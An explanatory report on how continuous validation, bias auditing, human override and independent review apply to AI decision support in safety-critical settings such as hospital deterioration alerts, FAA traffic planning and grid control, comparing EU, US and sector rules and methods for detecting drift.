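# Continuous validation, bias auditing, human override and independent review for AI in safety-critical operations

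## What is being required, and of which systems?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now supply information to people whose mistakes can kill, such as nurses choosing which patient to see first, specialists planning the flow of aircraft into a busy airport, and operators keeping a power grid in balance. Four requirements, each answering a different question, recur in the rules and guidance for such systems: continuous validation, bias auditing, human override and independent review.

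- Continuous validation means that an organisation keeps gathering evidence, for as long as it uses a system, that the system does what its intended use needs, and acts when results cross limits set in advance. Does the system still work, in this place and for this purpose?
- A bias audit is a planned, recorded examination, repeated at set intervals, for differences in errors or benefits between groups that nobody designed and the task does not justify. Whom does the system serve worse than others?
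- Human override gives the person who receives an output a documented way to reject or replace it, and gives the organisation a way to take the whole system out of use. What can people do when the system is wrong?
- Independent review puts the system and its evidence before people who did not build it and do not gain from its approval. Why should anyone believe the answers to the other questions?

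All four requirements appear in a paper that EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, presented to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific in September 2026, although the paper gives fairness far less space than the other three. The work of meeting them usually falls to the developer, which builds the system or places it on the market, and the deploying organisation, which uses it in its own operations. Within the deploying organisation, the decision-maker is the person who receives the system's output and is accountable for what happens next.

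### What makes an operation safety-critical

Engineers define "safety-critical" by the consequences of failure. Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* (2002) defines a system as safety-critical if its failure might endanger life, cause large economic losses or do extensive environmental damage. Knight named medicine, commercial aircraft, nuclear power and weapons as the traditional fields, and argued that emergency telephone lines, electricity supply and water management belonged with them. NASA's software engineering handbook (*SWE-205*) extends the term from equipment to activities, covering any operation that could lead to severe injury, major damage or mission failure if performed improperly.

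That definition rightly includes lateness, because software that never touches a patient can still do harm by delaying help. On 26 October 1992 the London ambulance service switched the whole city at once from manual dispatch to a computer-aided system. The system worked at first, but as calls mounted during the day it became almost unusable and ambulances went out very late. Knight saw good reason to think that people died or were harmed.

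Software can be safety-critical without controlling anything. Another of Knight's cases involves two structural analysis programs, which engineers use to work out whether a design will bear its load. In May 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission alerted holders of reactor licences and construction permits to 150 reported errors in these programs. The commission did not know how nuclear plants had used the results in their safety analyses. NASA covers this kind of dependence by asking its engineers whether the software processes or displays data that people use to make safety-critical decisions. Laws define their own categories, such as "high-risk" AI in the European Union and "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies, but NASA's question identifies the systems relevant to this report.

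### Informing a decision and taking it

An AI system informs a decision when a person receives its output, can weigh it against other information and remains responsible for the result. It makes the decision when its output takes effect with no person in between. Hospital software may score patients for the risk of sudden decline, and a nurse then decides whether to call a doctor. An insulin pump that adjusts the dose automatically makes the decision itself. In defence, image-recognition software may mark possible military vehicles in drone footage, and an analyst then judges whether the marked objects are military vehicles.

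In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories). According to the FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), SMART analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints to predict traffic and find conflicts before aircraft depart. FAA staff review every recommendation, and the heads of local air traffic facilities can accept or decline scheduling suggestions, according to the agency's account in Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*. SMART cannot take control of an aircraft. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines already use a tool from the same company. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), the airline's Bret Peyton called it "a decision-making aid" and said it took a while to convince the dispatchers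 of that.

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas power grid, describes decision support that gives control-room staff recommendations in real time. The American Public Power Association, summarising a white paper from the North American grid reliability body NERC, reports that many are considering AI because real-time operation demands ever more attention, vigilance and abstract reasoning. Those demands also leave operators less attention for checking what the AI recommends.

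Between informing and deciding there are degrees, and regulators have built scales for them. EASA uses four levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Assists a person in getting information, analysing it or deciding |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while people oversee it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

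Medical regulators start with how clinicians use the software's output. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities, distinguishes software that informs clinical management, software that drives it, and software that diagnoses or treats. According to FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, the forum combines this role with the seriousness of the patient's situation to assign one of four risk categories. The legal news site JD Supra places software that detects early signs of a disease in the "drives" group, one step above software that only informs, though a hospital may regard such a tool as merely giving advice.

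Any of these labels can mislead if nobody asks how much people rely on the output. EASA's paper has a useful rule for the software tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A human signature at the end of the process is therefore weak evidence of verification unless the signer had the time and information to find an error.

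### A hospital alert in numbers

In a fictional example, a hospital group runs an alert for patients about to deteriorate, meaning they will soon need urgent treatment or intensive care. The system scores 10,000 patients each month, and 500 of them deteriorate.

| | Deteriorate | Do not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| No alert | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

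Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-events that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%. Despite these rates, only about 30% of the alerts nurses receive are correct (400 of 1,350), a share called the positive predictive value. Nurses receive about 45 alerts a day across the group, of which about 13 concern a patient who really is getting worse. Most alerts are false because stable patients outnumber the others by 19 to 1, so even a 10% error rate among them produces 950 false alarms.

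Overall accuracy, the share of all patients the system classifies correctly, is a poor guide in such a case. The alert scores 89.5%, while a system that never raised an alert would score 95% despite missing all 500.

If the software states a probability for each patient, it must also be tested for calibration, which means that the stated probabilities should match observed frequencies. Among patients given a 20% risk, about 20 in every 100 should deteriorate. A system can rank patients correctly and still fail this test, for instance by stating 40% when the true figure is 20%. A doctor who takes that number at face value will then act too often.

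EASA's rule about verification applies differently to the two rows of the table. A nurse can check every patient in the top row at the bedside, and a false alarm takes up time and patience. No one makes a special visit to check the 8,650 patients in the row below, for whom the system raised no alert, and these include the 100 patients it missed. If staff have come to treat the lack of an alert as reassurance, they are relying on an output that no one verifies.

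### Validation, verification, monitoring and audit

Validation means gathering evidence that a system does what its intended use requires, in the conditions of that use. Verification is the narrower check that the system meets its specification. For example, a specification might require an alert to reach the ward's screen within one minute of a score passing the threshold. Verification establishes that alerts arrive on time, while validation has to establish that they identify the right patients early enough for staff to help them. A system can pass verification and still fail validation because its specification set the wrong threshold or the wrong thing to predict.

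Validation therefore depends on a clear statement of intended use. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) lists the elements of such a statement: the medical purpose, the condition, the patients, the users, the setting, when the software should not be used, and its inputs, outputs and place in the workflow. The forum treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts differ. Evidence from adult surgical wards is thus weak support for using the same alert on a maternity ward, where normal heart rates and blood pressures are different.

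Monitoring means collecting measurements while the system is in use, such as alerts per day, missing inputs or response times. It becomes continuous validation only when somebody compares the measurements with what the intended use needs and has decided beforehand what to do if they fall short. A dashboard that no one has a duty to act on is only monitoring. An audit is an examination at a particular time, against stated criteria, with a record of what the auditors looked at and found. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) also uses "auditing" for continuous checks on a deployed system, so it is worth asking who examined an "audited" product, what they examined and when.

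### Why approval at release is not enough

Traditional safety engineering requires most of the proof at the start. IEEE's definition, *Safety Critical*, refers to evidence of reliability that developers must produce before deployment. This suits software that follows rules written by a programmer and doesn't change, such as a program that multiplies a patient's weight by a dose per kilogram and will still do so correctly in ten years.

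A learned model is different because nobody wrote its rules. The developer fits it to past records, and it reproduces the statistical patterns in them. Its accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the data it is given, and EASA holds that such a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. If the data change, the model can become wrong without any fault in the code. This is called drift, meaning a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them that can make a system less accurate.

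The hospital alert can drift in each of these ways and still pass every test the developer ran before release. A laboratory may bring in a new analyser whose readings run slightly higher, so that the model starts to classify healthy patients as ill. A new treatment may mean that a pattern of vital signs which used to precede a collapse no longer does. The mix of patients may also shift. If the hospitals begin to admit milder cases and only 250 patients a month deteriorate, then with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the system catches 200 of them and raises 975 false alarms, and its positive predictive value drops from 30% to 17%.

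More rigorous testing before release can find certain classes of failure, as Vadlamani and colleagues accept, but some of the relevant conditions arise only after deployment. Users change their behaviour in response to the system's outputs and put it to uses that its developers did not foresee. Developers can also game approval tests. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars met the limits in the laboratory and exceeded them on the road. For such reasons, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call for repeated validation and verification after deployment in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*.

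Learned models differ from ordinary software in degree. The London dispatch system contained no learned model, but it also broke down when conditions moved beyond what it could handle. Everyone could see that failure within a day. A model that has drifted keeps producing scores in the usual form and at the usual speed, so the staff who read them may have no reason to suspect a problem. Approval before release is still necessary, because a hospital should not discover a fault while treating patients if a test could have found it earlier. This approval is the first round of validation, and its results hold only for the version, place and period tested.

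### How the four requirements depend on each other

EASA advises authorities to consider its themes together "rather than as separate checklists", and adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Human override, for example, is more useful when the person knows where the system fails. Suppose the hospital alert relies heavily on a rising heart rate, and so tends to miss patients on beta-blockers, which hold the heart rate down. A nurse who knows this will trust her own judgement when such a patient looks grey but the system gives no alert. Without that knowledge, she has the same right to overrule the system but is much less likely to use it well. She has to learn this from validation that breaks results down by type of patient, or from a bias audit if the patients on these drugs are mostly old.

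When nurses on one ward begin to reject most alerts, their intervention records (the system's output, the person's response, the reason for it and the result) may be the earliest sign that something there has changed. An independent reviewer needs those records and the validation results, and without them can assess little beyond the developer's own description of the product. Independent review also protects validation, bias auditing and human override, because the staff who run these checks often work for the managers who bought the system.

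On 9 October 2026, 25 members of Congress asked the FAA to pause its AI system, SMART, in the airspace around Washington, saying that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. Airways Magazine reported that they asked how the agency had validated the models' accuracy, how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data, and whether officials had completed a signed safety risk document before launch. They also asked whether controllers and traffic specialists can override a suggestion once the head of their facility has accepted it, and how the FAA records and evaluates such decisions. The agency told a newspaper that it was continuing to test SMART, train staff and assess the programme. About a month later, it had extended the system to the whole country, as Broderick reported in *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (2026).

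## What do laws and regulators require today?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers all four requirements in more detail than any other law, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were not ready on time.

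The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires US federal agencies to follow minimum practices for their "high-impact" AI. It set these out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. Medical devices, aircraft, vehicles and weapons have their own rules, which cover AI with varying precision.

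In the table, "binding" means that an authority can enforce the rule. A recommendation leaves the organisation free to do something else.

| Regime | Continuous validation | Bias audit | Human override | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (duties not yet in application) | Binding on developers and deploying organisations | Binding check of data sets, no repeated audit of results | Binding | Outside body for medical devices, self-assessment for most stand-alone systems |
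| M-25-21, US federal agencies | Binding, where feasible | Partial: agencies must look for unlawful discrimination | Binding | Binding, by a reviewer inside the agency |
| US medical devices | Incident reports binding, performance monitoring mostly recommended | Mostly recommended | Mostly recommended | Binding before sale for most AI devices |
| EU civil aviation | General safety rules binding, AI rules in preparation | No AI-specific rule | No AI-specific rule | Binding certification |
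| Automated lane keeping, UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding on the manufacturer | No rule | Binding | Binding, by an approval authority |
| US autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 | Binding tests before use and after changes | General principle only | Binding | Senior officials, for some weapons |

### Which systems the AI Act covers

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated version of the Act. A system is high-risk if it is a product under listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale. It is also high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use. Annex III includes software that sorts emergency calls, dispatches ambulances or ranks patients in emergency care, as well as safety components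 in road traffic management, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

| System | Duties start | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls, dispatch and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 | The developer |
| Safety components in energy, water, road traffic and digital infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | The developer |
| Medical devices that need an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 | An outside body, under device law |
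| Machinery | 2 August 2028, through machinery law | Whoever machinery law specifies |
| Aircraft, road vehicles, trains and ships | When each sector's law takes up the requirements | The sector's own authorities |
| Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Never | Nobody, under this Act |

The hospital alert from the previous section would normally take the product route, because EU device law requires an outside assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A tool that ranks patients as they arrive at an emergency department could qualify by both routes. Under the amended Article 43, its developer would follow the procedure in device law. Article 113, which sets the dates, does not cover tools that qualify by both routes, so it is safer to assume the earlier date applies.

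Aircraft, road vehicles, trains and ships are in a separate part of the Act's product list, and the European Union moved machinery there in July 2026. Almost none of the Act's duties apply to these products directly, so an airline using AI built into an aircraft has no duties under Article 26, which covers organisations that deploy AI. Instead, the European Commission has to carry the requirements over into each sector's law, under instructions that are stricter for some sectors than for others. For machinery, the new rules must reflect the Act's technical requirements (Articles 8 to 15) and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. For aviation, the Commission need only take Articles 8 to 15 "into account", and it has no deadline.

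A lot depends on the definition of "safety component", which the July amendment narrowed. It no longer covers software that serves only efficiency, convenience or other aspects unrelated to safety, but it does cover software whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the developer intended. For example, a European grid operator might have two advisory tools in its control room. One proposes cheaper dates for routine maintenance and probably falls outside the definition. The other recommends which lines to switch to prevent an overload, and falls within it because a wrong recommendation could cut the power to a hospital.

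Developers of systems on the Annex III list can also claim an exemption if they conclude that their system does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only prepares material for a person's assessment. The developer makes this judgement itself, writes down the reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Systems that profile individuals cannot use the exemption, and scoring patients by their state of health very probably counts as profiling.

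### Systems already in use

The Act may not apply to older systems for a long time. If a developer has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Drift does not count as a design change, so a system's accuracy can decline for years without the Act applying to it.

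Developers and deploying organisations must make systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline appears in a paragraph of the regulation about systems already on the market, so a public hospital buying a new system in 2029 should not count on the extra time. The law firm Cooley, however, gives 2030 as the deadline for all high-risk systems meant for public authorities.

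The postponement formally covers only part of the Act. Articles 43 (conformity assessment), 72 (monitoring after sale) and 73 (incident reports) have applied since 2 August 2026. But they concern only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines those systems, has been postponed, so the three articles don't cover any systems until Article 6 applies.

### What developers will have to do

For continuous validation, Article 9 requires the developer to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use and to feed it with data from that use. The developer must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds fixed beforehand, but Article 9 requires these tests only before sale. Article 15 requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the developer must declare that level in the instructions for use. The Act sets no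 minimum figure, but the declaration is still useful. If the developer of a deterioration alert declares 80% sensitivity, for example, every hospital can compare its own results with that figure.

Article 17 requires developers to document the validation procedures they will carry out before, during and after development, and how often. The Act uses "validation data" more narrowly, to mean the data developers use to tune a model. Article 72 also requires post-market monitoring, in which the developer collects and analyses performance data from the field throughout the system's life to check that it still complies. The original Act required the Commission to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan, but the European Union has amended this. The Commission will instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first duties start.

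The law's requirements on bias are narrower than a bias audit. Under Article 10, developers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must represent the people and setting for which the system is intended. These duties apply only to the data, and balanced data does not guarantee equal error rates once the system is in use. Article 13 requires developers to state the system's performance for specific groups in the instructions, but only "when appropriate". Nobody has to repeat the comparison between groups at set intervals. The July amendment moved the legal basis for using sensitive personal data in bias checks to a new Article 4a and extended it to deploying organisations, but did not require them to check for bias.

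On human override, Article 14 is unusually concrete. The developer must build the system so that the people overseeing it can

- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
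- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" covers the whole list, so developers and regulators can still argue over how much a given product needs.

The rule on records is weaker. Article 12 requires systems to log events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor operation. The log must identify the people who checked the result only when the system performs remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Article 12 does not expressly require a hospital alert system or a grid tool to record that a nurse or an operator rejected its output, or why, so its logs could be complete and still lack usable records of human intervention.

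Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This includes harm that a system causes indirectly, so it can cover decision support. Developers must report an incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure is affected. For medical devices, harm to health is reported under existing device law, and Article 73 adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

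### What deploying organisations will have to do

Article 26 sets most of the duties for hospitals, utilities and other deployers. They must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. To the extent that they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative. They must also monitor the system's operation and keep its logs for at least six months.

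Under Article 26, a deploying organisation that has reason to think normal use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the developer and the authority without undue delay and suspend the system. The article sets no threshold for suspension. A hospital that has never measured the system's sensitivity on its own patients may have no reason to suspect a risk, in which case the duty never arises. The duty's effect therefore depends on how seriously the hospital takes monitoring, which Article 26 ties to the developer's instructions.

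Two of the July changes affect how these duties will work. Article 4, the general rule on AI literacy, previously required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Organisations must now take measures to support staff in learning but need not guarantee any particular level, though the stricter Article 26 still governs the people who oversee high-risk systems. The Commission can also lift duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products whose own sector law protects people equally well. Deploying organisations will keep their duties under Article 26, which is outside that range. The Commission must specify the cases by 2 August 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives August 2028, which does not match the article.

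### When developers may assess themselves

In a conformity assessment, a developer shows, before sale, that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For every use on the Annex III list except biometrics, Article 43 prescribes internal control, in which the developer checks its own quality system and documents, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. These uses include emergency triage, ambulance dispatch and the control of power and water supplies. For products such as medical devices, the assessment follows the sector's law and usually involves a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has approved to test and certify products. Some sector laws let manufacturers skip the notified body if they apply official standards in full, and the amended Article 43 keeps that option.

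Requirements for outside assessment are uneven. An outside body will examine software that helps a radiologist read a scan, but the developer of a dispatch system like the one that failed in London in 1992 will approve its own product. The Commission can later extend assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III uses. Certificates for products last at most five years, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the developer set out the change in advance in a change control plan.

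National authorities can enforce these duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### US federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21 has applied to federal agencies' own use of AI since April 2025. It classifies AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services and traffic control, and the diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment of patients. This presumption holds even if a person makes the final decision. A deterioration alert in a federal veterans' hospital would therefore count, but the same alert in a private hospital would not, because the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public.

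For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before use in a way that reflects real conditions. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code or data must find another way, such as querying the system and studying its answers.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the purpose, expected benefit, data, effects on rights, costs and dates for reassessment. The official who accepts the risk must sign it.
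3. Monitor performance and harmful effects during use, looking for changes in the system, its data and its setting.
4. Train the operators on the specific system, and repeat the training periodically.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and intervention, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback.

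Together, the second and third practices come close to continuous validation, although agencies need to monitor only "where feasible" and choose their own limits. The impact assessment must describe what the data contain about legally protected groups, when applicable, and how the agency will reduce any unlawful discrimination. Agencies must also monitor for breaches of civil rights law. But an agency could do all this without comparing the system's sensitivity between groups, so neither practice amounts to a bias audit. A lower sensitivity for one group of patients may do harm without breaking any discrimination law.

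The impact assessment must include an independent review by someone within the agency who was not involved in developing the system. The official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments but may go ahead despite them. The reviewer and the developers can still answer to the same agency head, who may be keen to see the system in use. The memorandum also tells agencies to remove bureaucratic barriers and adopt AI faster, which may add to the pressure on reviewers.

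Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they follow the practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI function. This duty is stricter than the one in Article 26 of the EU AI Act because missing paperwork triggers it even without any sign of danger.

An agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice after finding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is broad, and the safeguard against abuse is mainly publicity. The officer must renew each waiver yearly, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with the reasons. Pilot programmes are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them, though agencies must still apply the practices where they can. The memorandum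 does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices.

SMART, the FAA's traffic-planning system, appears to fall within the presumption for traffic control. If so, the FAA must follow the practices, hold a waiver or document why SMART is not a principal basis for its decisions. The FAA would find it hard to claim the pilot exemption for a system used nationwide. The signed safety risk document that members of Congress asked about would be similar to the impact assessment.

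### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates developers of medical software through binding law and also issues recommendations, known as guidance. Its main document on AI across a product's life is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued in January 2025 as a draft for comment. The draft recommends that developers report performance for subgroups of patients, describe how clinicians will use the output, and plan how to monitor performance after sale. FDA guidance is non-binding even in its final form, so a developer may use another method if it satisfies the statute and the regulations. In practice, though, a company that wants a quick approval has good reason to follow the guidance.

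The binding rules are older and more general. Most AI devices need FDA clearance or approval before sale, so an outside reviewer examines their evidence. Developers must run a quality system and investigate complaints. They must also report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, normally within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission, unless the FDA has already authorised it in a change control plan. The FDA can also make a recommendation binding for one type of device by adding it to that type's special controls, or for one product by making it a condition of approval.

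Incident reports are a poor substitute for continuous validation. A hospital can report an injury only if someone connects it with the software, and when an alert fails to appear, the patient's decline looks like the course of the illness. The device rules generally do not require a hospital to check an AI product's accuracy on its own patients. Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, chiefly software that lets clinicians independently review the basis of each recommendation. The strongest rule on bias comes from civil rights law. In 2024 the federal health department told hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

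### Aviation, automated driving and defence

Aviation authorities already certify aircraft, approve organisations and collect reports of safety occurrences under rules that cover AI as they cover any other equipment. Rules written for machine learning are still at an early stage. EASA published its first formal proposal, a set of technical specifications and guidance on trustworthy AI, in November 2025. Much of it would be "acceptable means of compliance", which an applicant may replace with another equally effective method. Some articles of the European Union's main aviation regulation already carried an instruction to take the AI Act's requirements into account. In July 2026, the EU extended that instruction to seven more articles, which widened the basis for later binding rules. In the United States, the FAA set out its approach in a 2024 roadmap that imposes no duties.

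Many countries apply regulations on automated driving drawn up at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), while the United States relies on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. An approval authority must examine the system and audit the manufacturer's safety management before sale, and the manufacturer must monitor incidents in traffic afterwards. Drivers must be able to take over by steering, braking or accelerating, and the car must record each such override. This duty to record interventions is clearer than any in the AI Act, although the record shows only that the driver took over and how, not why. In January 2026, a UNECE working party approved a draft of a wider regulation on automated driving systems. It relies on a safety case (a structured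 argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and on reports from vehicles in use.

The US Department of Defense governs autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it last rewrote in January 2023. M-25-21 leaves national security systems to other policies, so Vought refers agencies to this directive for weapons. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and trained operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department must test weapons under realistic conditions and retest them after changes. Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in urgent cases. The directive does not require bias audits, but it refers to the department's ethical principles, which include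 a commitment to minimise bias. If software that marks possible military vehicles in drone footage for an analyst is not part of a weapon, the directive does not cover it, even though the software can influence a decision to strike.

### Which requirement binds most often

Of the four safeguards, independent review is the one most often required by law. Five of the six regimes already require some form of it, and the AI Act will do so for medical devices. But much of this review happens before release, and in US agencies and the Department of Defense the reviewers belong to the organisation that wants the system. Bias auditing is required least often. None of the six regimes imposes a general duty to compare a system's errors between groups at set intervals, and the closest equivalents cover only training and test data or unlawful discrimination.

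## How can a deploying organisation tell that performance has slipped?

Rules that require monitoring mostly leave the method to the organisation. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (January 2026) notes that American and European regulators urge monitoring without specifying how to detect a decline. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked outsiders what prompts them to evaluate a device more closely and how they respond when its performance declines. Rao and colleagues report that a participant at 2025 workshops held by NIST, the US standards agency, said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

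The statistics themselves are well established. Manufacturers developed control charts to notice when a production line had changed, and hospitals later took them up to watch the quality of care. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, show how to apply them to clinical AI. Continuous validation then runs through seven steps:

1. Fix the intended use and the measures that show whether the system fulfils it.
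2. Measure a baseline at the site.
3. Choose limits, and decide what happens when a result crosses each of them.
4. Collect inputs, outputs and outcomes.
5. Test whether the results have changed by more than chance would explain.
6. Investigate the cause.
7. Act on it, and record what was done.

### Measures and a local baseline

Together, the measures should form a claim that could turn out to be false. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) says that such a claim has to identify the system, the behaviour expected of it, the acceptable limit and the conditions. For example, "version 4 of the alert flags at least 75% of the adult inpatients who deteriorate, at least an hour before they do" is usable, whereas "the alert works well on our wards" contains none of these details.

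A hospital needs its own baseline because the developer's figures come from other patients and other equipment. It can get one by running the system without showing staff its scores, then comparing those scores with what happened to the patients. The fictional hospital group from the first section has 500 deteriorating patients a month. If the alert flags 80% of them in the first month, the true sensitivity could easily be 3.5 percentage points higher or lower. After three months, the uncertainty shrinks to about 2 points. The simplest control charts treat the baseline as exactly known, so a hospital that ends this silent run too early may spend years comparing its results with an inaccurate baseline.

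### Three kinds of drift

The inputs to an AI may change, and this can greatly affect its results. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 breast X-ray systems in the United Kingdom and found that software versions, processing settings and dose levels all varied. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI on past screening images. It would have called back 10.9% of the women whose images came from a newer scanner model, against 6.3% for an older model by the same manufacturer. A screening service that replaced its scanners could see a similar jump immediately.

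The event may become more or less common, as when the hospital group began to admit milder cases and the share of correct alerts fell to 17%. Nurses would rightly find the system worse, but the model itself would be as good as before, so retraining it would be the wrong first step.

The relation between inputs and outcome may also change, so that the same readings imply a different risk. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before there was a vaccine. If used on vaccinated patients, it would dangerously overestimate their risk.

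Real events often combine all three kinds of drift. A pandemic changes who comes to hospital, how many of them die and what a given symptom means. The kinds are still worth separating because each needs a different repair: correcting a faulty data feed, moving the alert threshold or refitting the model.

### What shows at once and what has to wait

A hospital can run some checks from the first day, without waiting for patient outcomes. It can count how often the system runs, how many inputs are missing and how many alerts it produces, and check whether the inputs have their usual spread. These checks catch gross faults quickly. If a software update cuts off the heart-rate feed, for example, the count of missing values rises within minutes.

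A manager who watches only the number of alerts can miss a fall in performance. The hospital's alert system normally produces 1,350 alerts a month, and chance alone can move that figure by about 100 either way. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, the system misses 50 more deteriorating patients each month, but the total only drops to 1,300 alerts, which is well within the normal range.

An organisation can measure accuracy only once it knows the outcomes, and how long that takes depends on the task. Staff learn within a day or so whether a patient has deteriorated, and traffic planners can compare a forecast with the actual traffic the same evening. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months to find the cancers that screening had missed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that outcomes are often late,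 expensive or unavailable, and proposes separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance.

Organisations can check performance sooner by using a substitute for confirmed outcomes. Five radiology societies suggest in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* that hospitals compare the AI's result with the radiologist's final report. However, a radiologist who has seen the AI's result may have followed it, so agreement can rise while accuracy stays the same or falls.

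Finding missed events takes extra work if nobody looks at the unflagged cases. For software that clears normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images. Events missed by the deterioration alert are easier to find, because hospitals record emergency calls, transfers to intensive care and deaths for every patient, flagged or not. However, treatment prompted by an alert can change those outcomes.

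### Why a change in inputs settles little

An organisation can check a model's inputs at once, but a change in them does not necessarily mean that accuracy has fallen. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A test on the images and the model's outputs detected the change in the data when the pandemic arrived, with some delay, but the model's AUC (area under the curve) hardly changed. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with a condition a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

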